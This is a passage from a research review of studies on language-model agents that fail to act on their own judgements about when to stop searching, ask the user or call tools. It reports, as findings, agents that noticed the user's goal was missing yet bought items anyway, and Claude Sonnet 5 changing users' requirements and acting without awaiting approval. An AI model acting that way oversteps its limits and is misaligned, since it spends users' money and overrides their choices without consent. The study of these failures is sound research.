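An agent may have good reasons to keep searching. The basic prompt mentions neither the budget nor the penalty for not answering, so another search appears to have no downside, and the source might recover. This may explain some of the behavior, especially for Haiku. It answered only 1 of 284 questions under the basic prompt and nearly all of them once it was told the budget and penalty, so missing information was probably a large part of why it failed to answer. But missing information doesn't explain the contrast, which stayed near or below zero for most models even after they had the relevant information.

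Zhang and colleagues also used a side-channel question to ask the three smallest models to estimate their probability of eventual success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it. So no shared misconception explains why all three kept searching. When a model's own estimates favoured answering immediately, it usually didn't answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

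The belief measurements count against the objection for those two models but partly support it for Qwen3-8B, because a model that expects too much from further searching has a reason to search. These figures are all self-reports under a separate prompt, which told the models only that they had an unspecified number of searches left. There are no such measurements for the larger models.

The agent may also have stayed with the source because it had nowhere else to look, which made leaving too much like giving up. Zhang and colleagues added a second search tool with an intact copy of the paragraphs, described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, typically right after the first useless result. Apparently, these two models can act on a useless result when the alternative is another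 search. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions, and its success rate fell to 5%, from 50% when the main tool worked.

The agents also can't report that the source is broken, because none of their three actions allows it. A model that tends to avoid unsupported claims then has no good option, and searching on may be the least bad one. An action such as "report that the search failed" would have shown how much of the continued searching comes from this tendency.

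A rival explanation is that the judgement itself is faulty. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, argue that an agent becomes less objective about search results after issuing the query itself. They collected 245 cases in which the summaries returned by Google were clearly irrelevant, so the right move was to search again. Models did about 15–30% better when the same results appeared as outside reference material than when the conversation showed the model issuing the search.

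They scored the model's next action, though, which was either a new search or a visit to one of the pages. A model could recognise the results as irrelevant and visit a page anyway, so the experiment can't show whether the model's judgement was distorted or the model ignored it. The side-channel judgements in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* do distinguish the two. The copied conversation included the agent's own searches, the most likely source of distortion, yet the judgements were almost always right. But the results were unrelated paragraphs, which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Distorted judgement could still explain part of the problem when results are closer to the topic.

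### Letting the harness count

In the enforced version, the harness sends the side-channel question after every result and counts consecutive "useless" replies. At five, it adds a message that searching is unavailable for this turn and that the agent must give its final answer. The model still receives this order as text, but an unconditional order is much easier to follow than a rule with a condition. In a separate test, the three smallest models followed the same wording at 89–98% of decision points.

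Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* says sequential testing began during the Second World War. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, perhaps a thousand. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the outcome after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald.

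In Wald's test, the observer chooses after each observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other or continue. The choice depends on the likelihood ratio L, the probability of the data so far if the second hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the first is true. The observer accepts the second hypothesis when L reaches an upper threshold A, accepts the first when L falls to a lower threshold B, and continues in between. If α is the tolerable risk of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis and β the risk of wrongly accepting it, good approximate thresholds are

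A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α).

To apply this test to a search tool, we take the first hypothesis to be that the source works and the second that it has failed. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent judges a failed result useless with probability 0.99 and a real one with probability 0.45, since many real results don't help either. Each judgement of "useless" then multiplies L by 0.99/0.45 = 2.2. If we accept a 2% risk of abandoning a working source and a 5% risk of trusting a failed one, A is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. Four such judgements in a row give L ≈ 23 and five give L ≈ 52, so an agent using the test abandons the source after the fifth.

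The enforced rule is cruder than Wald's test. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five by trying values on 100 development questions, and a single useful result resets the count to zero. Wald's basic test also assumes that the truth stays fixed, whereas these sources fail and recover. But in both, the evidence determines when to stop. An agent that keeps searching until its deadline ignores that evidence, as the Navy's original test did by firing every round.

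The enforced rule raised success by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the open models and by 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains were largest on the source that failed throughout, where Haiku went from no correct answers to 38%. The rule rarely did harm on sources that recovered or never failed. Success there stayed within a five-point margin of the unaided agent's in 18 of 20 comparisons, and Qwen3-8B narrowly missed the margin in the other two. When given sixteen actions instead of eight, the agents still answered at the same point. The harness produces the positive contrast under this rule by design, so the contrast is not a finding.

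To test how much of the gain depends on the judgements, Zhang and colleagues kept the rule but replaced each judgement with a random draw that came out "useless" as often as the model's own judgements had on the development questions. The real judgements did only 1.1 to 2.9 points better than the random draws. The random draws also helped, because an agent that otherwise never answers benefits from almost anything that makes it answer. They produced about three quarters of the gain over the unaided agent for Qwen2.5-7B, about half for Llama-3.1-8B and about a fifth for Qwen3-8B.

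The signal doesn't have to come from the model either. When the failed results were unrelated paragraphs, a program that marked a result useless if it contained few of the question's words worked about as well as the model's own judgements. The program did worse when the failed results were on the right subject. In that case, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 6% of questions with the program and 14% with its own judgements.

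The side-channel questions add three to five model calls per question. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these calls by having a program look for phrases in the first two sentences of the agent's reasoning. Such a program can make serious errors, as Wang's poker experiment showed, but this one only had to recognise whether the agent had called a result useful or useless. On labelled examples, 97% of its "useless" classifications were correct. For Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, the success rate stayed within about one point of the rate with separate questions. The program couldn't help Qwen2.5-7B much, because that model usually wrote no judgement.

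Adding the budget text to the enforced rule helped Qwen2.5-7B most, with a gain of 13.8 points over the rule alone. That model's main fault was answering too soon, which the budget text discouraged. The rule only prevented late answers.

In the main experiment, a source that had failed five times in a row never recovered. Zhang and colleagues also ran a schedule in which the source recovered after exactly five failures, just as the rule took effect. On that schedule, the rule lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B. Anyone setting the threshold for such a rule has to know roughly how long their own tools stay broken.

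### Fresh questions, harder failures and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues had defined the time-matched contrast after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they could have picked a favourable measure. They therefore fixed it as the main outcome and repeated the central comparisons on 300 new questions. All nineteen predictions held. The unaided open models again had negative contrasts, and the enforced rule again raised success, by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

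The pattern also appeared on FEVER, a dataset of claims that the agent must label as supported or refuted. After judging the source useless five times, the unaided agents answered on at most 3% of claims. The enforced rule raised success by 13 to 20 points, but this overstates the rule's benefit, because a random guess is right half the time on this task and giving no answer always counts as wrong. On the source that failed throughout, the three models scored 49%, 61% and 66% under the rule.

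Real search tools rarely return completely unrelated paragraphs. One harder test used misleading paragraphs from the question's own set as the failed results, and another returned the right pages with the decisive sentences removed. The models' judgements became less accurate, and the share of results they called useless fell to 76–97%. The agents also answered more often after five useless judgements, on 2–23% of questions in the first test and 5–21% in the second. The gap between judgement and action therefore persists with on-topic failures, but it is narrower than in the headline figures. These failures are still simulated, and nobody has run the same measurements on tools that break on their own.

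More reasoning did not make the agents base their decision to stop on the evidence. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, up from 11% without it. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the source would have recovered after two failures. Its contrast was +0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.17, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

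Search-R1 shows that training a model to search doesn't necessarily teach it when to stop. On a failing source, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%. The model also called 89% of real results useless, so it had no reliable judgement to act on, and its continued searching is not clear evidence of a judgement-action gap. *SAAS* (2026) suggests a cause. In its experiments, a search model trained with a reward for correct final answers came to search by default. Such a reward encourages searching in general but carries no information about whether the next search is still worthwhile.

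Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. Without help, it answered 69 of 100 questions on a source that failed throughout. Zhang and colleagues did not save most of its judgements, so they compared sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result on. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had never worked. Its stopping therefore depended partly on the evidence, but it is unknown whether it followed the model's own judgements. Sonnet 5 still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule applied. The rule raised its success rate on the failing source from 40% to 51%, but the 2.2-point gain across all six schedules could be due to chance. The experiment used 100 questions and included no larger Anthropic model, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains in stronger systems.

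The scoring also hides a drawback of making agents answer. Wrong answers and missing answers both count as zero, so a guess can only raise the score. But 170 of Haiku's 284 forced answers were wrong, and the three smallest models were wrong more than 80% of the time. A model's memory can also be out of date, which is often why someone gave it a search tool. If users would act on a wrong answer, the developer should keep the five-in-a-row rule but have it make the agent report a failed search or switch to another source.

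## Asking the user or acting at once

Some missing facts are not in any collection of documents because only the user knows them. An assistant that has to book a meeting can't look up how long the user wants it to last. It can ask, which takes the user's time, or go ahead with what it has. Sun studied this control decision in two further experiments, again comparing a fused call with an explicit rule on IBM's small Granite model. The explicit version did clearly better in both. But neither experiment recorded what the model judged in the fused call, and the explicit version had advantages besides its rule.

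### Booking a meeting with missing details

The system must create a calendar event with four fields: date, start time, duration and attendees. The correct event is always a 30-minute meeting with Jack at 11:30 on 17 February 2026. The opening request leaves out between zero and four of the fields, and in some variants it also replaces a value with a vague reference such as "Jack's usual slot". A language model plays the user, who knows the correct values but reveals only what the system asks for. Each of the eight scenarios is run ten times. A run lasts at most six turns, and in each turn the system either asks a question or tries to book. A run succeeds only if the system books an event with all four fields correct.

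The fused call reads the conversation and chooses "clarify", with a question, or "execute". Its prompt lists the four fields and tells the model to execute once it has everything it needs. In the explicit version, one call marks each field as provided or not provided. Code divides the number of confirmed fields by four to get the signal, and a confirmed field stays confirmed for the rest of the run. The decision rule then tries three branches in order:

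1. If the last action was a booking that failed validation, ask.
2. Otherwise, if all four fields are confirmed, book.
3. Otherwise, ask about all the unconfirmed fields in one question.

A separate call writes the question. Both versions use the same prompt to write the event itself.

| Missing fields | Success, fused call | Success, explicit rule | Failed bookings per run, fused call | Failed bookings per run, explicit rule |
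|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 2.90 | 0.10 |

The fused call's first move hardly depended on what was missing. It tried to book immediately in 90% of runs each with zero, one, two and four fields missing, and in 55% with three. When all four are missing, as in "Schedule a meeting", asking about them one at a time and then booking takes five turns. That leaves room for one mistake, but the fused call made almost three on average.

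These decisions are plainly bad, but they don't show that the model contradicted its own assessment, because the fused call wrote only an action and sometimes a question. The same model could usually identify the missing fields in the separate check, but the prompt for that check helped a lot by defining what counts as a value for each field.

The definitions include "Jack's usual slot", a phrase from the test, as an example of a value that doesn't count. This apparently unfair hint can't explain the gap, because in the one scenario with that exact phrase, the fused call also succeeded every time, and the explicit version had more failed bookings (1.2 per run) than in any other scenario.

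The ban on blind retries probably mattered more. The explicit version books only when all four fields are confirmed, so a failed booking means the check or the event writer made a mistake. Because of the ban, the system then asks the user a question instead of retrying, which gives the run a chance to recover. Asking about all the missing fields at once also saves turns, especially when four are missing, where the gap is widest. The fused call could have done both of these things, but its prompt didn't suggest them. Sun didn't test a fused prompt with those two instructions added, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separating the assessment from the action.

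### Tracing a fault to one prompt

The best argument for the separation comes from repeating the experiment with Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. The explicit version again beat the fused call, which succeeded in 30–75% of runs depending on the number of missing fields. But the explicit version succeeded less often with one field missing (75%) than with two (100%), which is odd because the task should be easier with only one missing.

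In the log of the failed runs, the signal was correct at 0.75, and the list of missing fields correctly contained only the duration. The rule also correctly led the system to ask a question. But the question writer then wrote "What time should the meeting start?", although the user had already given the start time. The simulated user answered only that question, so the system never got the duration. Sun changed the question writer's prompt to forbid questions about fields that weren't missing, and changed nothing else. When the request simply omitted the duration, success rose from five runs in ten to all ten.

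The fused call writes out its questions, so an engineer reading its log would also have noticed a silly question. But the engineer couldn't have told whether the model had identified the start time as missing or had identified the need for the duration and worded the question badly, and these faults need different repairs.

Another fault in the log came from the request to meet "the usual team". The check accepted this as a list of attendees, and the event writer copied the phrase as if it were a name. When the booking failed, the rule forced the system to ask the user a question, but the system only asked for confirmation, and the user said yes. Locking confirmed fields makes this kind of error hard to undo.

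### Finding one person among two hundred

The other experiment needs more than one signal. The system has to find a particular person in an invented organisation of 200 people, each with a department, role, location, project and level. The user gives only some of these attributes. The system can *clarify* (ask for a missing attribute), *execute* (visit a candidate and see the full profile) or *backtrack* (reject that candidate and try another).

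The first signal measures whether the system has enough information. It is 1 divided by the number of people who match the description. The second is meant to measure whether the system is on the right track. After a visit, code computes the share of the other candidates who match the person visited on the attributes missing from the description, so an unusual profile gets a low score.

Before any visit, the rule executes if the first signal is at least 0.4, which means there are at most two candidates, or if only one attribute is unknown. Otherwise it clarifies. After a visit that scores below 0.5 on the second signal, it clarifies if many candidates and enough turns remain, and otherwise backtracks. The number of candidates matters because it makes sense to try the next person if only one is left, but it is better to ask if there are nine.

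Sun ran five scenarios twenty times each. One comparison version can only visit people. Another is the fused call with advice added to its prompt that asking first is usually safer when there are many candidates, and that the model can either backtrack or ask after a wrong visit.

| Scenario | Visits only | Fused call | Fused call with advice | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: one candidate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
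| S2: 13 candidates | 45% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| S3: two candidates, first visit always wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4: ten candidates, first visit always wrong | 65% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| S5: 12 candidates, a wrong visit also shrinks the pool | 60% | 35% | 35% | 100% |

The advice helped in two more runs in S2, one more in S4 and none in S5. Sun presents it as the explicit version's decision logic in words, but it is much vaguer. It gives no threshold and doesn't cover the case where one attribute is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' stated rule, to answer after five useless results in a row, was a better test of whether a model can carry out a rule from its prompt.

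S5 is the scenario that is supposed to show what prompting can't do. The user is looking for a manager in Engineering on project Alpha, and there are five turns. Sun added ten such people to the organisation to create the right conditions. The printed run of the explicit version goes like this:

1. Twelve people match, so the first signal is 0.083. The system asks for the location and learns that it is Tokyo. Five people remain: the target at level L3, D and E at L1, F at L2 and F2 at L4.
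2. The signal is now 0.2, but only the level is unknown, so the rule executes. The experiment always sends the first visit to D, who is the wrong person. D scores 0.25 on the second signal, because one of the four others shares D's level. The code then also removes E, who is at the same level as D. Three people remain and the first signal rises to 0.33.
3. The system backtracks and visits F, who is also wrong.
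4. It backtracks again and finds the target.

Removing E is not a valid inference, because D being the wrong person gives no information about E, even though they share a level. If each of the four remaining people were equally likely to be the target, this step would remove the right person a quarter of the time. It is safe here only because Sun gave the target a different level. The second signal has a similar problem, since a person with a typical profile isn't necessarily the one the user wants. By Sun's formula, the target should get the minimum score of 0.05, because nobody else in the pool is at L3, but the printed run gives 0.95.

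### Whether the prompted model lacked information

Sun attributes the fused call's 35% in S5 to *missing state*. The pool shrank after the visit to D, and the explicit version tracked the change, but the fused call never received it. A model that acts badly because it lacks a fact isn't contradicting itself, and the natural fix is to put the fact in the prompt. Sun's main text says the updated pool was not available to the model, but the appendix says the model did see the new count on the third turn, after wasting the second on a question or a random backtrack in 65% of runs.

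The published averages fit neither account. The fused call asked 0.05 questions per run and made 4.1 wrong visits. Suppose a program never asked anything and visited people at random. After the forced wrong visit, it would have four more visits among eleven people, so it would succeed in 4/11 or 36% of runs and make 4.1 wrong visits on average. That is almost exactly what the fused call did. (The visits-only version behaves the same way and got 60%, but a difference of five successes in twenty runs could be chance.)

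The model could also have solved the task without knowing that the pool had shrunk. It could see that twelve people matched and that two attributes were unknown. Asking for both attributes would have left one person, with enough turns for the forced visit to D. In S5, the explicit version averaged 2.0 questions and no backtracks, which suggests that it usually asked for both and that the printed run, with one question and two backtracks, is not typical. If so, removing candidates contributed little to the explicit version's 100% score.

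So missing state is a reasonable explanation for some failures of prompted systems, but S5 doesn't demonstrate it. In the calendar task and in S2, the fused call also had the information it needed. The failures there were poor decisions, and we don't know what assessment, if any, led to them.

### Acting after admitting that the goal is missing

Other studies did record the models' judgements. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) separately asked ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether questions were ambiguous. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. However, the prompt told them to answer. Many models also labelled clear questions ambiguous,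 so part of the apparent recognition is just a tendency to say "ambiguous".

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, have stronger evidence, from newer models that could either take the next action or ask the user a question. They took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores, science experiments and shopping trips, and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but left the earlier actions and the current observation in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81% of its responses on chores, 37% on science and 95% on shopping.

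The models also stated judgements in their written reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 shopping actions, and a second model labelled its reasoning as acknowledging the missing requirements in 920 of them. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt didn't include the user's goal, guessed from its own earlier click that the user wanted grey curtains, and bought them. This is the same pattern as in the football question, but in much more capable models.

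Continuing is sometimes reasonable, though, because the earlier actions came from an agent that knew the task and so are evidence of what the user wanted. That might justify opening a cupboard, but it is a poor reason to spend the user's money when the agent could ask first. It is unclear how far the finding extends to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote very little reasoning and acknowledged the missing goal in at most 3% of its actions. It may not have noticed that the goal was missing, or it may have noticed without writing that down. On household chores, the model acted in 99.7% of responses when the recent history suggested an obvious next step, but in only 28.9% when a choice was still open.

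Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested an explicit score for missing information. Agents rated how incomplete a request was from 0 to 1 and had to ask a question at 0.5 or above. On average across five models, this improved decisions about when to ask. But on shopping tasks GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of the requests it asked about were complete. Sun's calendar check was a simpler task because the developer knew in advance which four fields an event needs, while there is no such list for a request for a shirt.

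### Stronger models and needless questions

A model doesn't always need to ask about a missing detail. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for when it should. Each way of filling in the missing information has a set of acceptable actions. If some action belongs to all of these sets, the model should take it. If no action belongs to all of them, but each set contains at least one, the model should ask. This rule ignores the downsides of asking, which a value-of-information calculation would take into account. If the user's requirements rule out every action, no answer about preferences will help, and the model should propose relaxing a requirement.

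In one of their examples, four residents rank four apartments, and the household picks the apartment whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest. One resident hasn't said whether they prefer apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model doesn't need to ask. If the same resident hasn't said whether they prefer apartment 1 or apartment 2, the winner depends on the answer, so the model has to ask.

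Control was implicit in these tests, but the prompt stated the criterion. Li and colleagues gave three models 2,160 tasks with three sets of output requirements. The original prompt required JSON, a structured text format, but described some fields loosely. A stricter version specified what each field must contain. A third version also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table gives the share of correct decisions and, in brackets, the share of fully correct responses, which also need a valid action, question or repair.

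| Output requirements | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% (50.8%) | 85.7% (32.2%) | 92.1% (50.8%) |
| Exact fields | 94.6% (94.4%) | 90.6% (87.1%) | 95.8% (95.8%) |
| Exact fields and evidence | 97.6% (97.5%) | 94.2% (91.8%) | 97.0% (97.0%) |

Two of the three models were already above 90% before the output requirements changed. The exact fields mainly corrected the content of the response. In a larger set of tasks with the original prompt, GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a requirement all 720 times, but it failed the full check every time because it didn't put the resulting action where the checker looked for it.

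The decisions also improved by about 5 to 8 points with exact fields and evidence together. So the format of the output can change what a model decides, as it may have done in Sun's retrieval experiment. But in an earlier test, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made slightly worse decisions with stricter requirements. And in a test on 360 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 90.6% of the time when it gave its decision first and 86.9% when it had to write its analysis first.

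The remaining errors mostly go in the opposite direction from Granite's. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors on the larger set, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. GPT-6 Astra was right on 98% of the apartment and meeting tasks but only 81% of those that required assigning objects to people, where it is harder to work out whether a shared solution exists. This looks more like miscalculation than a failure to act on its own conclusion. Li and colleagues didn't record a judgement separately from the decision, so we can't tell from their results whether the judgement-action gap persists in these models. The results do show that recent models can decide well without a separate rule when the prompt specifies exactly when to ask, whereas the agents that bought things for an unknown user had been told only that they could ask.

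A model can make a good decision and still fail in the exchange that follows. On 540 tasks that required a question or a relaxed requirement, the models had to wait for the user's reply before giving an action. GPT-6 Astra completed 99% of these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 76%. In 74 of its failures, Claude proposed changing the user's requirements and gave the resulting action without waiting for approval. A harness could have prevented this by holding the action back, but harnesses also cause failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 1% of the tasks because it wrapped nearly all its replies in code-formatting marks that the program reading them didn't accept.

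## Deciding whether to call a tool

A model deciding whether to use a calculator or a search engine has to judge its own abilities. A larger model may reliably answer from memory a question that a smaller model gets wrong, so whether the question needs a tool depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues define need relative to each model and find that small models' tool calls match their needs poorly. They attribute most of the errors to models failing to act on their own judgement, but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the mismatch.

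### What a model can do without help

Cheng and colleagues asked each model every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for that model and question if the model failed at least once, and unnecessary otherwise. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

They tested two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3 and 8 billion). With a calculator available, the models solved 4,000 generated arithmetic problems, which ranged from 21 + 59 to chains of more than thirty numbers. With a search tool, they answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The action failed to match the need on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. The counts for Qwen3-8B were:

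| | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the tool and called it | 438 | 69 |
| Needed the tool but didn't call it | 140 | 146 |
| Didn't need the tool but called it | 1,526 | 108 |
| Didn't need the tool and didn't call it | 1,896 | 494 |

On arithmetic, the two kinds of error total 1,666 of 4,000 problems (41.7%), and nearly all are needless calls. On TruthfulQA, they total 254 of 817 (31.1%), and most are missing calls. Qwen3-8B searched on only 69 of the 215 questions where it needed to. The same model used the calculator too often and the search engine too rarely, so a general tendency to call tools can't explain both.

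A program that never called a tool would have beaten Qwen3-8B on both datasets. It would have been wrong only where the model needed the tool, on 14.5% of the arithmetic problems and 26.3% of the factual questions. By the same calculation, never calling a tool would do better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. However, the measure counts a needless call and a missing one equally, even though a wrong sum can do much more harm than an unneeded use of a calculator.

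The line between necessary and unnecessary is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the number of tries. A model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time will still answer correctly on all ten tries about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). On average across the models, the tool counted as necessary for 26.2% of the arithmetic problems with five tries and 34.7% with fifteen.

A model that answers a question correctly ten times without a tool may still fail to answer it when a tool is available. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions without a tool, but only 63.5% when the prompt included a related tool that they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A model can therefore be right not to call a tool, by Cheng and colleagues' measure, and still not answer the question.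 A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also discouraged some calls that the models needed.

### From need to judgement to action

To find out where the mismatch arises, Cheng and colleagues split the decision into two steps:

question → judgement of need → call or no call.

They take the judgement from a probe, so it is a decoded judgement. The probe multiplies the activations h by a set of weights w_c, adds a constant b_c, and turns the result into a probability that the model needs the tool:

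P(needed) = σ(w_c · h + b_c),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A second probe, with weights w_a, predicts from the same activations whether the model will call the tool. On questions held back from training, the action probe worked well on both datasets, whereas the need probe was weaker on TruthfulQA.

Each set of weights is a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the Qwen models' middle layers, the directions were partly aligned on arithmetic. But in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its output, they were nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-70B, with cosines of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

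They take this as the reason why the judgement doesn't reach the action. But it may largely be the same mismatch measured another way. The counts for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic imply a correlation of only about 0.22 between needing the calculator and calling it. If two probes are trained on almost unrelated labels, we have little reason to expect their directions to agree.

Cheng and colleagues then traced each question through the two steps for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. An error can occur at the first step, when the probe's reading doesn't match the need for a tool, or at the second, when the action doesn't match the reading. If both steps go wrong, the errors cancel and the action is right. Errors at the second step alone were by far the most common.

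They also compared the probe's output with the model's tendency to call, measured as

P(call) = p(tool token) / (p(tool token) + p(best other token)),

where the tool token is the marker that opens a tool call. Many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so the model's uncertainty doesn't seem to explain them.

That conclusion fails if the probe detects only how difficult a sum looks. The result about confidence is also weakened because the comparison covers all the questions, apparently including those used to train the probe. For TruthfulQA, the training set is about 570 questions, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A linear classifier with so many inputs can fit almost any labels on so few examples, and its predictions on them will look confident.

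Steering the activations along the action direction corrected 94–100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66–99% on TruthfulQA, which shows that this direction affects behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction, because no output faithfully shows what a model judges internally. But they could have measured tool calls. If raising the decoded need had increased them, that would have been evidence that the model uses this information.

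They also had the models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before solving each problem. The answers were poor. On arithmetic, they scored between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the models mostly acted on their answers. Qwen3-8B contradicted its answer on 2% of the arithmetic problems and 13% of the factual questions, although Qwen3-4B did so on 36% of the factual questions. So when the models wrote down a judgement first, their errors usually came from the judgement rather than from failing to follow it.

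Cheng and colleagues give this test little weight because asking the question changed what the models did on up to 49% of problems. That is a fair reason not to treat the test as evidence of how the models normally behave. But if the test is discounted, the claim that the models knew better depends on the probe.

### Letting the probe decide

A harness can use the probe's output as a signal, whatever that output represents. Cheng and colleagues forced the tool token when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool and blocked the token otherwise. The table gives the share of misaligned calls on held-out questions. The last column, calculated from the full datasets, gives the share for a program that never calls the tool.

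| | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% |

Qwen3-8B's 32-point gain on arithmetic is the largest improvement, but removing the calculator would have produced about 27 of those points. The Llama result on arithmetic is better evidence for the probe, since neither always calling the tool nor never calling it comes close to 14.75%.

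Because the probe dictates the action, the misaligned share after the repair is the probe's error rate. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the models' answers improved. They tested the repair only on the two 8-billion-parameter models, and they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question. Their mismatch rates come only from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

A net improvement can also hide damage to decisions that were already right. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that could call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. On the small model Phi-3.5, their intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also acted on 93 decisions that had been correct and made 52 of them wrong. With four possible actions, a model steered away from one wrong action may also take another wrong one. On Qwen3-8B,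 two methods had nearly the same net gain, but when they moved a decision away from the original error, one reached the intended action 73% of the time and the other 64%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego measured the effect on answers in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They built tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place that the model could only look up. They tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. By default, the models averaged about one call per task or more, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

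Prompts gave poor control over tool use. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Describing tools as expensive reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points, and by 11.1 points on hard tasks. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. It may have failed to switch from prose to the required format, although the result looks like stating one action and taking another.

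Sun and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools, based on a single attempt. Its AUROC was 0.89–0.96, meaning that 89–96% of the time it ranked a random task that needed a tool above a random task that didn't. The harness uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which says either that the model can manage alone or that it needs a tool. The model then writes the rest of the reply and can still do the opposite of what that sentence says.

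On average, this saved 0.48 calls per task, or 38%, and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. But accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose by 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama models often did not act on the sentence. When Sun and colleagues forced the output format instead, they controlled the number of calls, but Llama-3.3-70B lost much of its accuracy.

In extra tests on Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues compared the probe with a direct question. They asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability it assigned to "No". At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy and the question gave 87.1%, so the activations contained a slightly better signal. A probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% at 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% at 0.456 for the main probe. Much of the benefit may therefore come from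 recognising difficult tasks in general. Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out surface cues.

The probe, retrained for each dataset, also cut Qwen3-4B's searches on ordinary question sets by up to 56%. But the full results suggest that most of this reduction was possible without detecting when a search was needed. On the set with the largest cut, the model made 670 searches for 250 questions by default (36.4% accuracy), 297 with the probe (39.2%), and 312 when the prompt simply said that tool use was mandatory (36.0%). The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be chance.

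### Asking the model which tools it needs

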